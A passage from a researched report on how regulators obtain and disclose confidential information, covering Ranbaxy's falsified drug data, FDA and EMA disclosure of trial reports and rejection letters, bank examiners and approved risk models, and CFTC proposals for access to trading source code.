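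*Dirty Medicine*, Katherine Eban's 2013 investigation for Fortune, describes what happened inside Ranbaxy. In 2004 inspectors working for the World Health Organization found irregularities at an outside laboratory that had tested the company's HIV drugs. Rajinder Kumar, Ranbaxy's new head of research, asked Dinesh Thakur, an engineer, to find out how widespread the problem was. Thakur's team compared the company's filings with its underlying records and concluded that filings for more than 200 products in more than 40 countries contained invented data. Kumar presented the findings to members of the board. Both men later left the company, and in 2005 Thakur wrote to the FDA under a false name.

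The FDA inspected Ranbaxy's factory at Paonta Sahib in northern India in February 2006, and in June it sent a warning letter about missing stability records. Federal agents searched the company's American offices in February 2007. In September 2008, more than three years after Thakur's first message, the FDA blocked imports of more than 30 drugs from Paonta Sahib and a second factory, at Dewas. In February 2009 it stopped reviewing applications that relied on data from Paonta Sahib, under a policy for companies whose data it can't trust.

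In May 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, three under the drug law and four for false statements to the FDA. According to the Department of Justice, the company admitted that it had tested some batches weeks or months after the dates it reported. It had also run some tests on the same day or within a few days of each other that should have been months apart. Samples had been kept for unknown periods in a refrigerator, where a drug may well keep better than on a pharmacy shelf, and the company had not told the FDA. It paid $150 million in a criminal fine and forfeiture and $350 million to settle civil claims, $500 million in all. Thakur received a whistleblower award of about $48.6 million.

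Reviewers at a desk had little chance of detecting this, because they can check whether the numbers in a filing are complete and consistent, but a person who invents numbers can easily make them consistent. Inspectors could compare the filing with the original laboratory records, and the gaps in those records became the first official evidence against the company. But the inspectors knew what to look for when they went to India because an insider had told them. Thakur's team had worked from internal documents, and inspectors by policy do not usually request findings of that kind.

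It is less clear that publishing the filings would have helped. A competitor's chemists might have noticed that some results looked too good, but they could not have learned about the refrigerator from the filings.

### What the FDA knew about antidepressants

The public can also lack important information when a company has told the regulator the truth. Before a company tests a drug on patients to support a US application, it sends the FDA its trial plan, including the main result it will measure. It later reports the results to the FDA, good or bad. But doctors learn about drugs largely from medical journals, and for decades companies could choose which trials to write up for those journals.

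In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former FDA reviewer, and his colleagues collected the agency's reviews of 12 antidepressants it had approved between 1987 and 2004. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The researchers then searched for a journal article on each trial and compared the article's conclusion with the FDA's.

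| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

Of the 51 trials in the published articles, 48 (94 percent) appeared positive, but the FDA judged 38 of all 74 trials (51 percent) to be positive. The published benefit was on average 32 percent larger than the benefit in the FDA's data, and the difference ranged from 11 to 69 percent for individual drugs.

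Each of the 12 antidepressants in the study still did better than a placebo, a dummy pill, when the researchers combined all of its trials. But the journals overstated the size of the benefit, which a doctor needs to know when choosing between an antidepressant and another treatment. The researchers could not tell how many of the missing trials the companies had never submitted to a journal and how many the journals had turned down.

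Much of this information was public, and none of it was a manufacturing secret. The FDA publishes its reviews of drugs after it approves them, and Turner's team got the documents from the agency's website, earlier freedom-of-information requests and other researchers. Few doctors read the reviews because they were long, hard to search and, for older drugs, often not online.

In 2007 Congress required companies to register most trials in a public database and, for approved drugs, to post the results there. Reporting has since improved. In a 2022 study of four newer antidepressants, Turner and colleagues found that journals had accurately reported seven of the 15 trials the FDA did not consider positive, while six of the 15 were still unpublished.

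### Publication of trial reports in Europe

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union, has gone further than the FDA in publishing what companies file. In 2007 two researchers at the Nordic Cochrane Centre in Copenhagen asked the EMA for the trial reports on two slimming drugs. The agency refused, citing commercial interests. The researchers complained to the European Ombudsman, who examined the reports and found no commercial secrets in them. In 2010 the EMA began to release such reports on request.

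Since 2015 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has had a policy of publishing the clinical reports behind its decisions without waiting for a request. These reports describe how a company ran and analysed a trial, and often run to thousands of pages. The company proposes which passages to black out and has to justify each one, but the EMA decides. Anyone who downloads a report must agree not to use it in an application to sell a drug. The first reports appeared in October 2016. The agency stopped publishing most of them in December 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, and resumed in 2023.

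Full reports can change what doctors believe about a drug. In 2014 Tom Jefferson and colleagues reviewed trial reports on the flu drug Tamiflu, obtained from the EMA and the manufacturer, Roche. They found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms from about 7 days to 6.3, but found no good evidence that it kept patients out of hospital. Governments had already spent large sums stockpiling it.

Drug companies object that, besides the results, a trial report shows competitors how to design a trial that regulators will accept, which may have taken years to work out. A competitor might also file the report with a regulator outside Europe, where the original company's data may have weaker protection.

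The American company PTC Therapeutics took these objections to court. A competitor had asked the EMA for the trial report on Translarna, PTC's drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. In 2015 the EMA decided to release the report with some details blacked out, including batch numbers, the method for measuring the drug's concentration and PTC's discussions with the FDA about the trial's design. PTC wanted the entire report withheld, arguing that EU law presumed all such reports confidential, so the agency did not have to assess them passage by passage.

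The EU's Court of Justice rejected this in January 2020. It held that the EMA may sometimes rely on a general presumption of confidentiality but never has to. A company that wants to keep a passage secret must explain how releasing it would cause specific harm, and the risk must be reasonably foreseeable rather than hypothetical. PTC had not explained this to the EMA before the agency made its decision.

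The Court ruled against the advice of its advocate general, Gerard Hogan, who had recommended a presumption of confidentiality. PTC lost largely because it described its secrets too broadly, and xAI lost before the California judge six years later for much the same reason. The passages about PTC's measuring method stayed secret, and a company that prepares its objections carefully can still keep similar material out of a published trial report.

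### The FDA's rejection letters

When the FDA decides it can't approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter, which lists the deficiencies and often suggests how to fix them. In an analysis by the consultancy Avalere Health, cited by the regulatory affairs society RAPS, 37 percent of drugs and biologics received one in the 2018–2022 review cycle. For decades the FDA kept the letters confidential, and companies chose what to tell their investors and the public.

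In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases, as Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* recounts. The releases included 93 of the 687 reasons given in the letters, about 14 percent. That figure probably overstates the concealment, because a press release can reasonably leave out a minor question about packaging. But seven of the letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one of those companies mentioned this in its press release.

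In 2010, an FDA task force had proposed publishing the letters, but the agency did not act on the proposal. Scott Gottlieb revisited the idea as commissioner and dropped it. He later said the obstacle was staff time rather than industry's objections, since someone has to go through each letter and black out the secrets.

The FDA began publishing the letters in July 2025, with about 200 that concerned only products it had later approved (Hogan Lovells, 2025). In September it posted 89 more, about pending or withdrawn applications, and announced that it would publish future letters soon after sending them. The FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) argues that selective disclosure by companies can mislead patients and investors. The agency also hopes that companies will learn from each other's failures.

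Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) finds that the FDA often blacks out much of the text about manufacturing and product quality in these letters, but leaves most of the criticism of clinical trials readable. This roughly protects what a competitor could copy while letting patients read what they would want to know.

In April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling filed a petition against the practice on behalf of an unnamed drug company. Dickos and Butler (2026), in *CRL Release Update*, describe its main objections:

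- Of 127 published letters about unapproved products, at least 36 revealed applications that nobody had previously made public.
- In almost half of all the letters, the FDA had not blacked out the substance of the deficiencies, and four contained detailed clinical information that was highly sensitive.
- Competitors can benefit for free from advice that the applicant spent months and a great deal of money to obtain.
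- Bad publicity may lead a company to abandon a drug that it could have fixed.

The petition asked the FDA to stop publishing, or at least to warn companies first. According to Pharmaceutical Executive (2026), the petitioner wanted ten days to contest each disclosure.

The legal objection is stronger than the commercial one. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the FDA will not disclose that an application exists before approving it, unless the application is already public knowledge. CSPI (2026), a consumer group that favours openness, acknowledges that the agency had believed it would have to change this regulation before publishing the letters. On the commercial side, Dickos and Butler note that the petition does not specifically accuse the FDA of releasing a trade secret. The complaint about free-riding is also partly a complaint about the policy's purpose. If a company avoids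 a badly designed trial because it has read about a competitor's, the competitor loses an advantage, but fewer patients take part in a trial that was never going to work.

The FDA has published the letters erratically since the petition. It paused publication in April 2026 and confirmed the pause in July, but posted 14 more letters within days (Fierce Biotech, 2026). Marty Makary, the commissioner who started the policy, asked Congress in April for explicit authority to publish and has since left the agency. The FDA has also announced plans for a rule to end the presumption that "the mere existence of a marketing application" is confidential (quoted by RAPS). A report on 12 November described another apparent pause (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*). By 2 December, however, the agency had posted the letters it sent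 in November to Summit Therapeutics and Capricor Therapeutics (Hobbs, 2026, *Watchdog Wednesday*).

Capricor's drug, like PTC's, is for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and November's rejection was its second. The company announced that the FDA had found "clinical deficiencies". *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy* (Wu, 2026) reports that the FDA, in its own statement, accused Capricor of "serious data integrity violations" in its main trial. The alleged violations included changes to the planned analysis after the fact and breaches of blinding, the rules that stop patients and researchers from knowing who is getting the drug. Capricor disputes the FDA's account. *A Letter That Never Arrived* (Corbit, 2026) reports that its chief executive also criticised the agency for describing a letter that the company says it never received. Anyone can now compare the rejection letter with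 the company's announcement, but checking which side is right requires access to the trial records.

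## Bank supervision: examiners inside the firm and approved risk models

Government examiners work inside the largest American banks all year, whereas a drug inspector usually spends a few days in a factory. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks, had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase.

Federal law lets an OCC examiner look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The examiner needs no suspicion of wrongdoing, and the law makes no exception for trade secrets. In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks through permanent teams. These teams mostly work from the supervisors' own offices, and the ECB sends separate teams into the banks for longer investigations.

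A bank's filing describes its risk model as of the filing date. An examiner who is still at the bank months later may find out that loan officers often override the model's ratings, that the bank tried a stricter version and dropped it, or that a trading desk has exceeded its risk limit for a week and is asking for a new formula. A truthful filing could leave out all of this. Examiners can also compare what managers tell the board with what they tell the regulator.

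Bank examiners read internal audit reports, which the FDA usually does not ask to see. In 2006, Congress made it easier for banks to be open with their supervisors by letting them share legally privileged documents, such as a lawyer's advice, without losing the privilege against anyone else.

### Confidential supervisory information

Examiners may not pass on what they learn about a bank, and the bank generally needs permission to publish its examination report. A drug company, by contrast, can publish its own rejection letter whenever it likes. OCC's *Bank Supervision* (2026) describes the agency's current rule, which requires prior approval with some exceptions and suggests that unauthorised disclosure may be a crime. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, generally requires approval too, according to Orrick's *FDIC proposes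 expanded sharing of confidential information without prior approval* (2026).

Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act covers bank examination records, so an agency can withhold them even if they contain no trade secrets or commercial information.

The OCC's main argument for secrecy is that banks would be less candid without it. Disclosure could also start a run. If a regulator announced that a bank was short of cash, depositors might withdraw their money and make the shortage much worse.

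In the summer of 2026 the FDIC and the OCC proposed to loosen their rules on non-public information, with comments due on 5 October (Morrison Foerster, *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information*, 2026). The OCC's version would exempt records that a bank creates for its own business and not in response to supervisors. It would also let a bank share supervisory findings with the Federal Reserve or the FDIC if the OCC did not object within 15 days (Sidley, *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References*). The heightened protection could end after 25 years, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026).

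Banks also have reason to worry about the security of the information agencies hold. In 2025 the OCC disclosed that hackers had been reading its staff's emails, including some about banks' financial condition. Two large banks, JPMorgan and BNY, reduced what they sent it electronically. In July 2026 the regulators said they would limit the sending and storage of the most sensitive material, review more of it on the bank's premises and tell banks of any compromise within 72 hours (Sanneh 2026, *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*). An examiner who reads a document at the bank and leaves it there works much as an inspector does in a clean room, but can also ask for documents the bank did not offer.

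### What an optimistic model is worth

Capital is the part of a bank's funding, mostly shareholders' money, that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of central banks and supervisors, sets the minimum at 8 percent of a bank's "risk-weighted assets". To calculate these, a bank multiplies each loan by a percentage that is higher for riskier loans. Regulators publish standard percentages. With permission, a bank may instead estimate how likely each borrower is to default within a year and enter that estimate into the Committee's published formula.

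The formula first works out the share of borrowers who would default in a year so bad that it should come only once in a thousand years:

bad-year default rate = N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)]

PD is the bank's estimated probability of default. N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. R measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together, and the rules specify how to calculate it from PD. Suppose a bank has lent €1 billion to companies for an average of two and a half years, and expects to lose 45 percent of what a defaulting company owes.

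| Step | Estimated PD of 1% | Estimated PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate in the bad year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Subtract the expected default rate | 13.0% | 9.3% |
| Multiply by the 45% loss on each default | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Adjust for the length of the loans | 7.4% | 5.6% |
| Minimum capital on €1 billion | €73.9 million | €55.7 million |

By halving its estimate, the bank reduces its required capital by €18 million, or about a quarter, though its borrowers are exactly as risky as before. That would support roughly another €326 million of similar loans. (Actual requirements are higher, because regulators add buffers to the 8 percent.)

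A supervisor cannot easily prove that the lower figure is wrong. In a portfolio of 100 companies that default independently, the chance of a year without defaults is 37 percent if each company's true annual probability of default is 1 percent, and 61 percent if it is 0.5 percent. A year without defaults is therefore weak evidence for the lower figure, and telling the two apart may take many years of records, including a recession.

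### How a supervisor approves a model

The details vary by country and type of risk, but approval generally involves five steps.

1. **Documentation.** The bank writes down the model's data, formulas, assumptions and known weaknesses, in enough detail for a qualified person who did not build it to understand how it works.
2. **Independent validation.** Bank staff who did not build the model, and whose pay should not depend on its results, test its logic and data. They need enough authority to stop the bank from using it.
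3. **Comparison with outcomes.** The bank checks its forecasts against what happened. For trading, the usual forecast is value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. A model set at 99 percent should be exceeded on two or three of 250 trading days. Under rules the Basel Committee introduced in 1996, a bank multiplied its value at risk by at least 3 to get its capital requirement. The multiplier rose once there were five such days and reached 4 at ten.
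4. **Supervisory approval.** The supervisor examines the model, often on site, and can approve it with conditions. The ECB may impose a "limitation", for example by barring the model for some loans or raising the capital figure it produces, until the bank has fixed a fault.
5. **Notice of changes.** In the EU, a bank needs fresh approval for a material change to a model and must notify the supervisor of smaller ones. This does part of the work of an identity check.

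The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued SR 11-7, the best-known American guidance on validating and controlling models, in April 2011. On 17 April 2026 they and the FDIC replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance still covers validation, outcomes and governance, but according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), it sets no enforceable standards, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. The agencies expect it to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The change does not repeal the separate, binding rules on models that banks use to calculate their capital.

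The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", with sections on testing, documentation and independent challenge (OCC, 2026). The framework is a resource for examiners and creates no new expectations for banks, according to Newsroom America (2026).

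### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. In 2012 its traders in London lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to pay their debts. Rivals nicknamed one of the traders, Bruno Iksil, the London Whale because the office's positions were so large. A US Senate subcommittee investigated the losses and published its report in March 2013.

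In January 2012 the office exceeded its limit on value at risk. The bank raised the limit temporarily, and at the end of the month it switched to a new model. The office's reported value at risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, while the traders kept adding to their positions. The bank had also told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, so a lower figure was useful for meeting both that instruction and the value-at-risk limit.

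Someone in the Chief Investment Office had built the new model. JPMorgan's inquiry found that it ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the model's estimate of volatility. The office had pressed the bank's model reviewers to hurry, and they approved the model before it had made all the improvements they wanted. The bank had therefore completed the second of the five steps but got little protection from it.

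In May 2012 Risk.net, a trade publication, asked whether and when the bank should have told its regulators about the new model (*OCC faces VAR vetting questions over JP Morgan loss*). The Senate investigators found that the bank had given the OCC notice. Its regular reports showed that the office had exceeded its limits, and it had told the agency that a new model would greatly lower the reported risk, but the examiners did not ask why.

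The bank had not been fully open either. Its reports to the OCC left out this portfolio's performance, and the OCC failed to notice when some of the office's monthly reports stopped arriving. According to the Senate report, JPMorgan had also stopped sending the agency daily profit figures for its investment bank for a time in 2011, on the orders of its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and said it feared leaks. JPMorgan probably did not expect much resistance, since it withheld ordinary business figures from a supervisor with full legal access.

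In 2010 OCC examiners had already told the Chief Investment Office to document its investment decisions better. Its head, Ina Drew, objected strongly, and the OCC did not make sure that the office complied.

After JPMorgan announced the losses, the OCC's head of large-bank supervision called them an "embarrassment issue" and told his superior that the bank was good at managing financial risk. Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going* quotes this remark and also quotes the comptroller, Tom Curry, admitting that there were "red flags we failed to notice and act upon". JPMorgan went back to the old model in May, which raised its reported average value at risk for the office in the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. In 2013 the bank paid about $920 million in penalties to American and British regulators.

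The OCC had enough information in January to ask the right question. More access would have helped only if someone had used it. A rule that kept the old limit in place until a supervisor had examined the new model might have helped more than adding a dozen examiners.

### Different banks, the same portfolio

The London Whale case involved one model at one bank. To find out how much models differ across banks, the Basel Committee gave banks the same hypothetical portfolios and asked each to calculate the risk. Banks can do this without revealing their formulas. Because the portfolios are identical, any difference in the answers must come from the models, the banks' data or the rules that national supervisors apply.

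In a test of trading portfolios published in January 2013, the highest capital figure for a diversified portfolio was more than twice the lowest. In July 2013 the Committee published a test of loans to governments, banks and large companies by 32 banks. The banks broadly agreed on how to rank borrowers by risk, but not on how risky those borrowers were. For a bank with a capital ratio of 10 percent, the choice of model could move the ratio by as much as two percentage points in either direction, though 22 of the 32 banks were within one point of the benchmark.

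The test can identify an outlier, but it can't establish which bank is right. All the banks may be too optimistic, and a bank with an unusual answer may have better data. The Committee also found that up to three-quarters of the variation in average risk weights between banks came from real differences in the assets they held, rather than from their models.

Two later papers give better evidence that banks' incentives affect their estimates. In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), Matthew Plosser and João Santos compared different banks' risk estimates for the same borrower, using large American loans that several banks had made jointly. Banks with less capital, which had more to gain from a low estimate, tended to report lower risk. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German loans after banks there began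 using their own models to set their capital requirements. Banks systematically underreported risk, and those that gained more from doing so underreported it more.

Both results could occur without anyone lying, because building a model involves dozens of defensible choices, such as how many years of data to use. A team that chooses the option favourable to the bank each time will end up with a low estimate of risk.

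### The ECB's review of models already in use

Between 2016 and 2021 the ECB re-examined models that European banks were already using to set their capital. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. The investigators recorded more than 5,800 faults, about 30 percent of them in the two most severe categories.

The ECB issued or prepared 253 decisions, 74 percent of which contained at least one limitation on a model. It estimated that limitations and approved model changes would together raise the risk-weighted assets covered by these models by 12 percent, or about €275 billion, and lower the banks' main capital ratios by 0.71 percentage points on average. Most of the increase in risk-weighted assets came from lending. Trading models accounted for only about €11 billion, although the review found some 900 problems with them at 31 banks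 (*ECB’s Trim found 900 flaws with 31 banks’ market risk models*).

The worst results were for loans to large companies and other borrowers that rarely default. Investigators found at least one severe fault in the estimates of default or loss in 96 percent of those investigations. This fits the example of the 100 companies, because when a bank has few defaults to learn from, both the bank and anyone checking its work have to rely on outside data and judgement.

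The ECB attributes some of the 5,800 faults to earlier national readings of the rules and to unclear guidance, so the figure is not a count of errors that banks made and hid. It also concluded that banks could go on using internal models. But supervisors had already approved these models, and in many cases a team with enough time on site found that they set capital requirements too low, so one approval at the outset was not enough.

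### The output floor

In December 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on a limit that works even if the supervisor cannot tell whether a bank's model is good. The bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its approved models and once with the regulators' standard percentages. The total it uses for its capital requirement may not be lower than 72.5 percent of the standard result. The EU began to phase in this "output floor" in 2025, starting at 50 percent and rising to 72.5 percent in 2030.

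The standard percentage for a company without a credit rating is generally 100. If the bank in the earlier example held only its €1 billion of loans to such companies, the floor would be €725 million of risk-weighted assets, which requires €58 million of capital. With an estimated default probability of 1 percent, the bank would already need €73.9 million, so the floor would make no difference. With an estimate of 0.5 percent, the floor would raise the requirement from €55.7 million to €58 million. If the bank cut its estimate to 0.1 percent, the requirement under the model alone would be €23.7 million, but the bank would still have to hold €58 million.

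So the floor caps how much a bank can gain from an optimistic model. The supervisor still has to check that the bank has put its loans in the right standard categories, which is much easier than checking a statistical model.

Banks object that the floor penalises those with safe loans. If 0.1 percent is the correct estimate, the bank in the example has to hold more than twice the capital its risks warrant. It may then sell some of its safest loans and make riskier ones that carry the same standard percentage, since its requirement would not change. This is a real drawback, and regulators allowed internal models to avoid it. But the evidence from Germany and from the ECB's review suggests that a supervisor who relied on the models alone would often require too little capital. For some loans to borrowers that rarely default, the Committee went further and stopped banks from using their own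 estimates of how much they would lose in a default.

The Collins Amendment, a 2010 provision of American law, had already set a stricter floor for the largest banks, in effect 100 percent, so their models could raise their minimum capital ratios but not lower them.

### Do resident examiners go soft?

Examiners who spend years in a bank's offices may come to see things as its managers do, and some will hope to work there. Economists call this "capture". In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why it had missed the risks that led to the financial crisis. His report described a culture of deference to the banks, and one person he interviewed had seen capture set in within three weeks. Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded her colleagues before the Fed fired her in 2012.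 In some of the recordings, broadcast in 2014, her colleagues seem reluctant to confront the bank. The New York Fed rejected her allegations, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

Regulators have some protection against this. The OCC moves the lead examiner at each large bank to another post every five years. Since 2004, federal law has barred a senior examiner who was recently in charge of supervising a bank from working for it for one year after leaving the government. Neither measure does much about examiners who defer to a bank simply because they believe it knows its business better than the government does, which seems to have been the problem at JPMorgan.

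Still, fewer examinations seem to lead to worse outcomes. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche, 2021) studies what happened after a regional supervisor of American savings institutions moved from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983. Many of its staff did not move, and examinations in the region fell sharply. The institutions there took more risks than similar ones elsewhere, and their failures cost more. This supports frequent examinations but not necessarily basing examiners inside the bank, because the study concerns how many examinations took place, not where examiners worked. The same choice between frequent inspection and resident examiners applies to AI companies, where some people now propose permanent supervisors.

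### Judging the supervisor

Secrecy makes capture harder to detect, because outsiders usually learn what examiners found, and whether they insisted on a remedy, only after a disaster. The Federal Reserve published its examiners' findings on Silicon Valley Bank seven weeks after the bank collapsed in March 2023. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In 2022, when its own model showed that it had exceeded a limit on interest-rate risk, the bank responded by assuming that depositors would leave their money in place for longer, which removed the breach without reducing the risk. Depositors and investors could have used this information a year earlier, though publishing it might have caused the run sooner.

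Publishing only after a bank fails also gives a distorted picture, because the public reads about warnings that supervisors did not enforce and almost never about warnings that saved a bank. The OCC's proposed 25-year limit on confidentiality would help historians, but most of the officials responsible will have retired by then.

Some of the pressure for openness comes from the industry and its regulators. Dinsmore's *FDIC Moves to Modernize Confidential Information Disclosure Rules* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in January 2026 that overly broad secrecy hinders sharing information about risks. Law360's *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'* reports that banks also want tighter limits on the confidential ratings examiners give them, and perhaps an end to the separate rating for management. The banks want to constrain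 examiners, which is different from letting the public judge whether examiners were too lenient.

Supervisors also have their own models. The Federal Reserve runs an annual stress test, which estimates how much large banks would lose in a severe recession and helps set their capital requirements. For years it published only part of how the test worked, reasoning that banks would otherwise arrange their portfolios to suit the formulas. In November 2025 it released the models' equations, variables and assumptions for public comment in *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models*. Bowman complained that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*. Outsiders can now check the test for mistakes, but banks can also use the published models to find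 loans whose risks the test underestimates.

The ECB's review offers a compromise on disclosing findings about individual banks. The ECB published the number of faults, their severity and the effect on capital, without revealing any bank's model or which bank had which fault. Readers can see from these totals that approved models had serious faults and that the ECB made banks hold more capital because of them, but they can't tell whether it was too lenient with a particular bank.

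## Source code in repositories, escrow and clean rooms

An examiner stationed inside a bank can ask for a risk model in person. Most regulators have nobody stationed inside the companies they supervise, and they may need to read a program only after something has gone wrong, perhaps years after its programmers have left. Until then, somebody has to store the code, and somebody has to decide who may read it.

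Regulators have considered repositories as well as escrow and clean rooms. In a repository, a company stores every version of its code, with a record of the changes, for officials to inspect. Some regulators combine these arrangements, as North Carolina does for voting machines.

| | Repository | Escrow | Clean room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the code | The company | An independent agent | Usually the owner |
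| What triggers access | An official's request, a vote of the agency or a subpoena | An agreed event such as bankruptcy, or a request that the law allows | A court order, an agreement or a regulator's rule |
| What readers may take away | Copies, unless the rules forbid it | The whole deposit, once the agent releases it | Notes, and perhaps a few printed pages |
| What can go wrong | Officials leak the code, or the company has not kept the right version | The deposit is incomplete, out of date or impossible to build | The owner leaves something out, or readers lack time and tools |

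### Regulation AT

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates American futures exchanges, where people trade contracts tied to the future price of wheat, oil or a share index. Computers place many of the orders. In the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, share-index futures fell and recovered very quickly. Official investigators concluded that executing one large sale automatically can set off such a fall when markets are already strained. Commissioner Rostin Behnam recalled in the Federal Register (2020) that a coding error in 2012 cost the securities firm Knight Capital more than $460 million.

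One clause of the CFTC's proposed *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015), or Regulation AT, would have made each firm it covered keep a "source code repository", with copies of all code in live use and a log of who had made each material change, when and why. It would have put the repository under the agency's ordinary record-keeping rule. According to LexBlog, this would have let any representative of the CFTC or the Department of Justice inspect the code, and the firm would have had to produce it promptly.

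Until then the government had needed a subpoena to get the code, as DTN's *CFTC Proposes Automated Trading Rule* (2015) reported. WilmerHale's *CFTC Proposes Regulations for Automated Trading* (2015) says firms could often negotiate the conditions under which they released their code and the government held it.

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called the source-code clause the most important in the proposal. It argued that regulators could not reconstruct a manipulative algorithm from market data alone. Exchange records show which orders a program sent but not why. A trader who places large orders and cancels them seconds later may have changed his mind, or may have written a program to mislead other traders with orders programmed to be cancelled before anyone could fill them.

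The industry's objections went well beyond the risk of theft:

- Some firms wanted the CFTC to need a subpoena every time, and some thought the clause unconstitutional.
- Others doubted that officials would understand the code, or that it would explain a bad trade without the log files, which record what the program did and in what order.
- Many firms rent trading software from suppliers who never show them the code.
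- One commenter wondered whether a trader who had built an algorithm in an Excel spreadsheet would have to get Microsoft to open up Excel.

Two trade associations for investment funds nevertheless accepted that firms should preserve their code, and mainly disputed the terms of access. Some commenters also seem to have feared that the government would collect all firms' code in one place, which the CFTC said it had never intended.

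The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), a revised proposal under the same title, removed source code from the ordinary record-keeping rule. Firms would keep their source code, records of changes and log files for five years if they produced them in the normal course of business. The CFTC could see them only through a subpoena or a "special call" (a demand from its market-oversight division), and the commissioners would have to approve either one. Staff might read the code at the firm or on computers with no network connection. The agency expected the revised rules to cover about 120 firms.

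Commissioner Christopher Giancarlo voted against the revision. In *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* (2016), he agreed that the CFTC should be able to examine code and pointed out that it already could. He objected that the owner would lose any say. A firm that receives a subpoena can challenge its scope, timing and manner before handing anything over, but a firm that received a special call could not. The proposal also did not stop the oversight division from passing the code to the enforcement division, which would otherwise have needed a subpoena.

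The CFTC answered that subpoenas are for investigating suspected violations, whereas its market-oversight staff might need to understand a disruption in which no one broke the law. That difference is real, but Giancarlo noted that a special call would be no faster than a subpoena, since both required a vote. The CFTC could also have kept the special call and given firms a right to object to it.

Giancarlo's argument about security is weaker. He listed recent breaches at government agencies, including one in which a former employee of the OCC, a bank regulator, copied thousands of files onto two thumb drives and could not find them. But code that the CFTC obtained by subpoena would have faced the same danger. His remedy was sensible, though. He wanted the rule itself to require officials to examine code on the firm's premises or on offline computers, and to return it afterwards. The CFTC had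 mentioned the first two precautions only as options for its staff.

He also feared imitation abroad, and thought the proposal would make a mockery of Washington's objections to China's demand for bank suppliers' source code.

The CFTC withdrew Regulation AT in June 2020 by three votes to two, and announced that it would not pursue rules that compelled firms to disclose source code without a subpoena. It instead proposed three "risk principles" for exchanges, which it adopted that December. These require exchanges to have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading, to apply risk controls to all electronic orders, and to notify the CFTC of significant disruptions.

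Chairman Heath Tarbert argued in the Federal Register that Regulation AT would have kept a 2015 list of controls in force as technology changed, and that exchanges understand these risks better than the regulator does. Commissioner Brian Quintenz called the source-code clause "likely unconstitutional". Behnam, who dissented, thought the principles required only what exchanges were already doing. Dan Berkovitz supported seeking comment on the principles but voted against the withdrawal. He conceded that parts of Regulation AT "may have been a bridge too far" but saw no reason to discard the rest.

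Berkovitz was probably right about preservation, because the withdrawal also removed the proposed duty to keep old code, which the funds' own associations had accepted. Unless some other rule makes a firm keep old versions, it may have overwritten the program behind a disruption before it receives a subpoena, and it could not then produce the code.

### Escrow and the North Carolina voting-machine law

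Businesses that depend on specialised software use escrow as insurance in case the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program. But a deposit that nobody has checked may be worthless. The simplest check is to confirm that the files open and match the inventory. Building the program on a fresh computer from the deposited material alone is a better test because it reveals a missing library, or a step that one engineer knew and never wrote down. Even a deposit that builds correctly may not be the version that customers run, so the escrow agent should also compare the result with the program in use. After each software update, the deposit is out of date until the supplier adds the new version.

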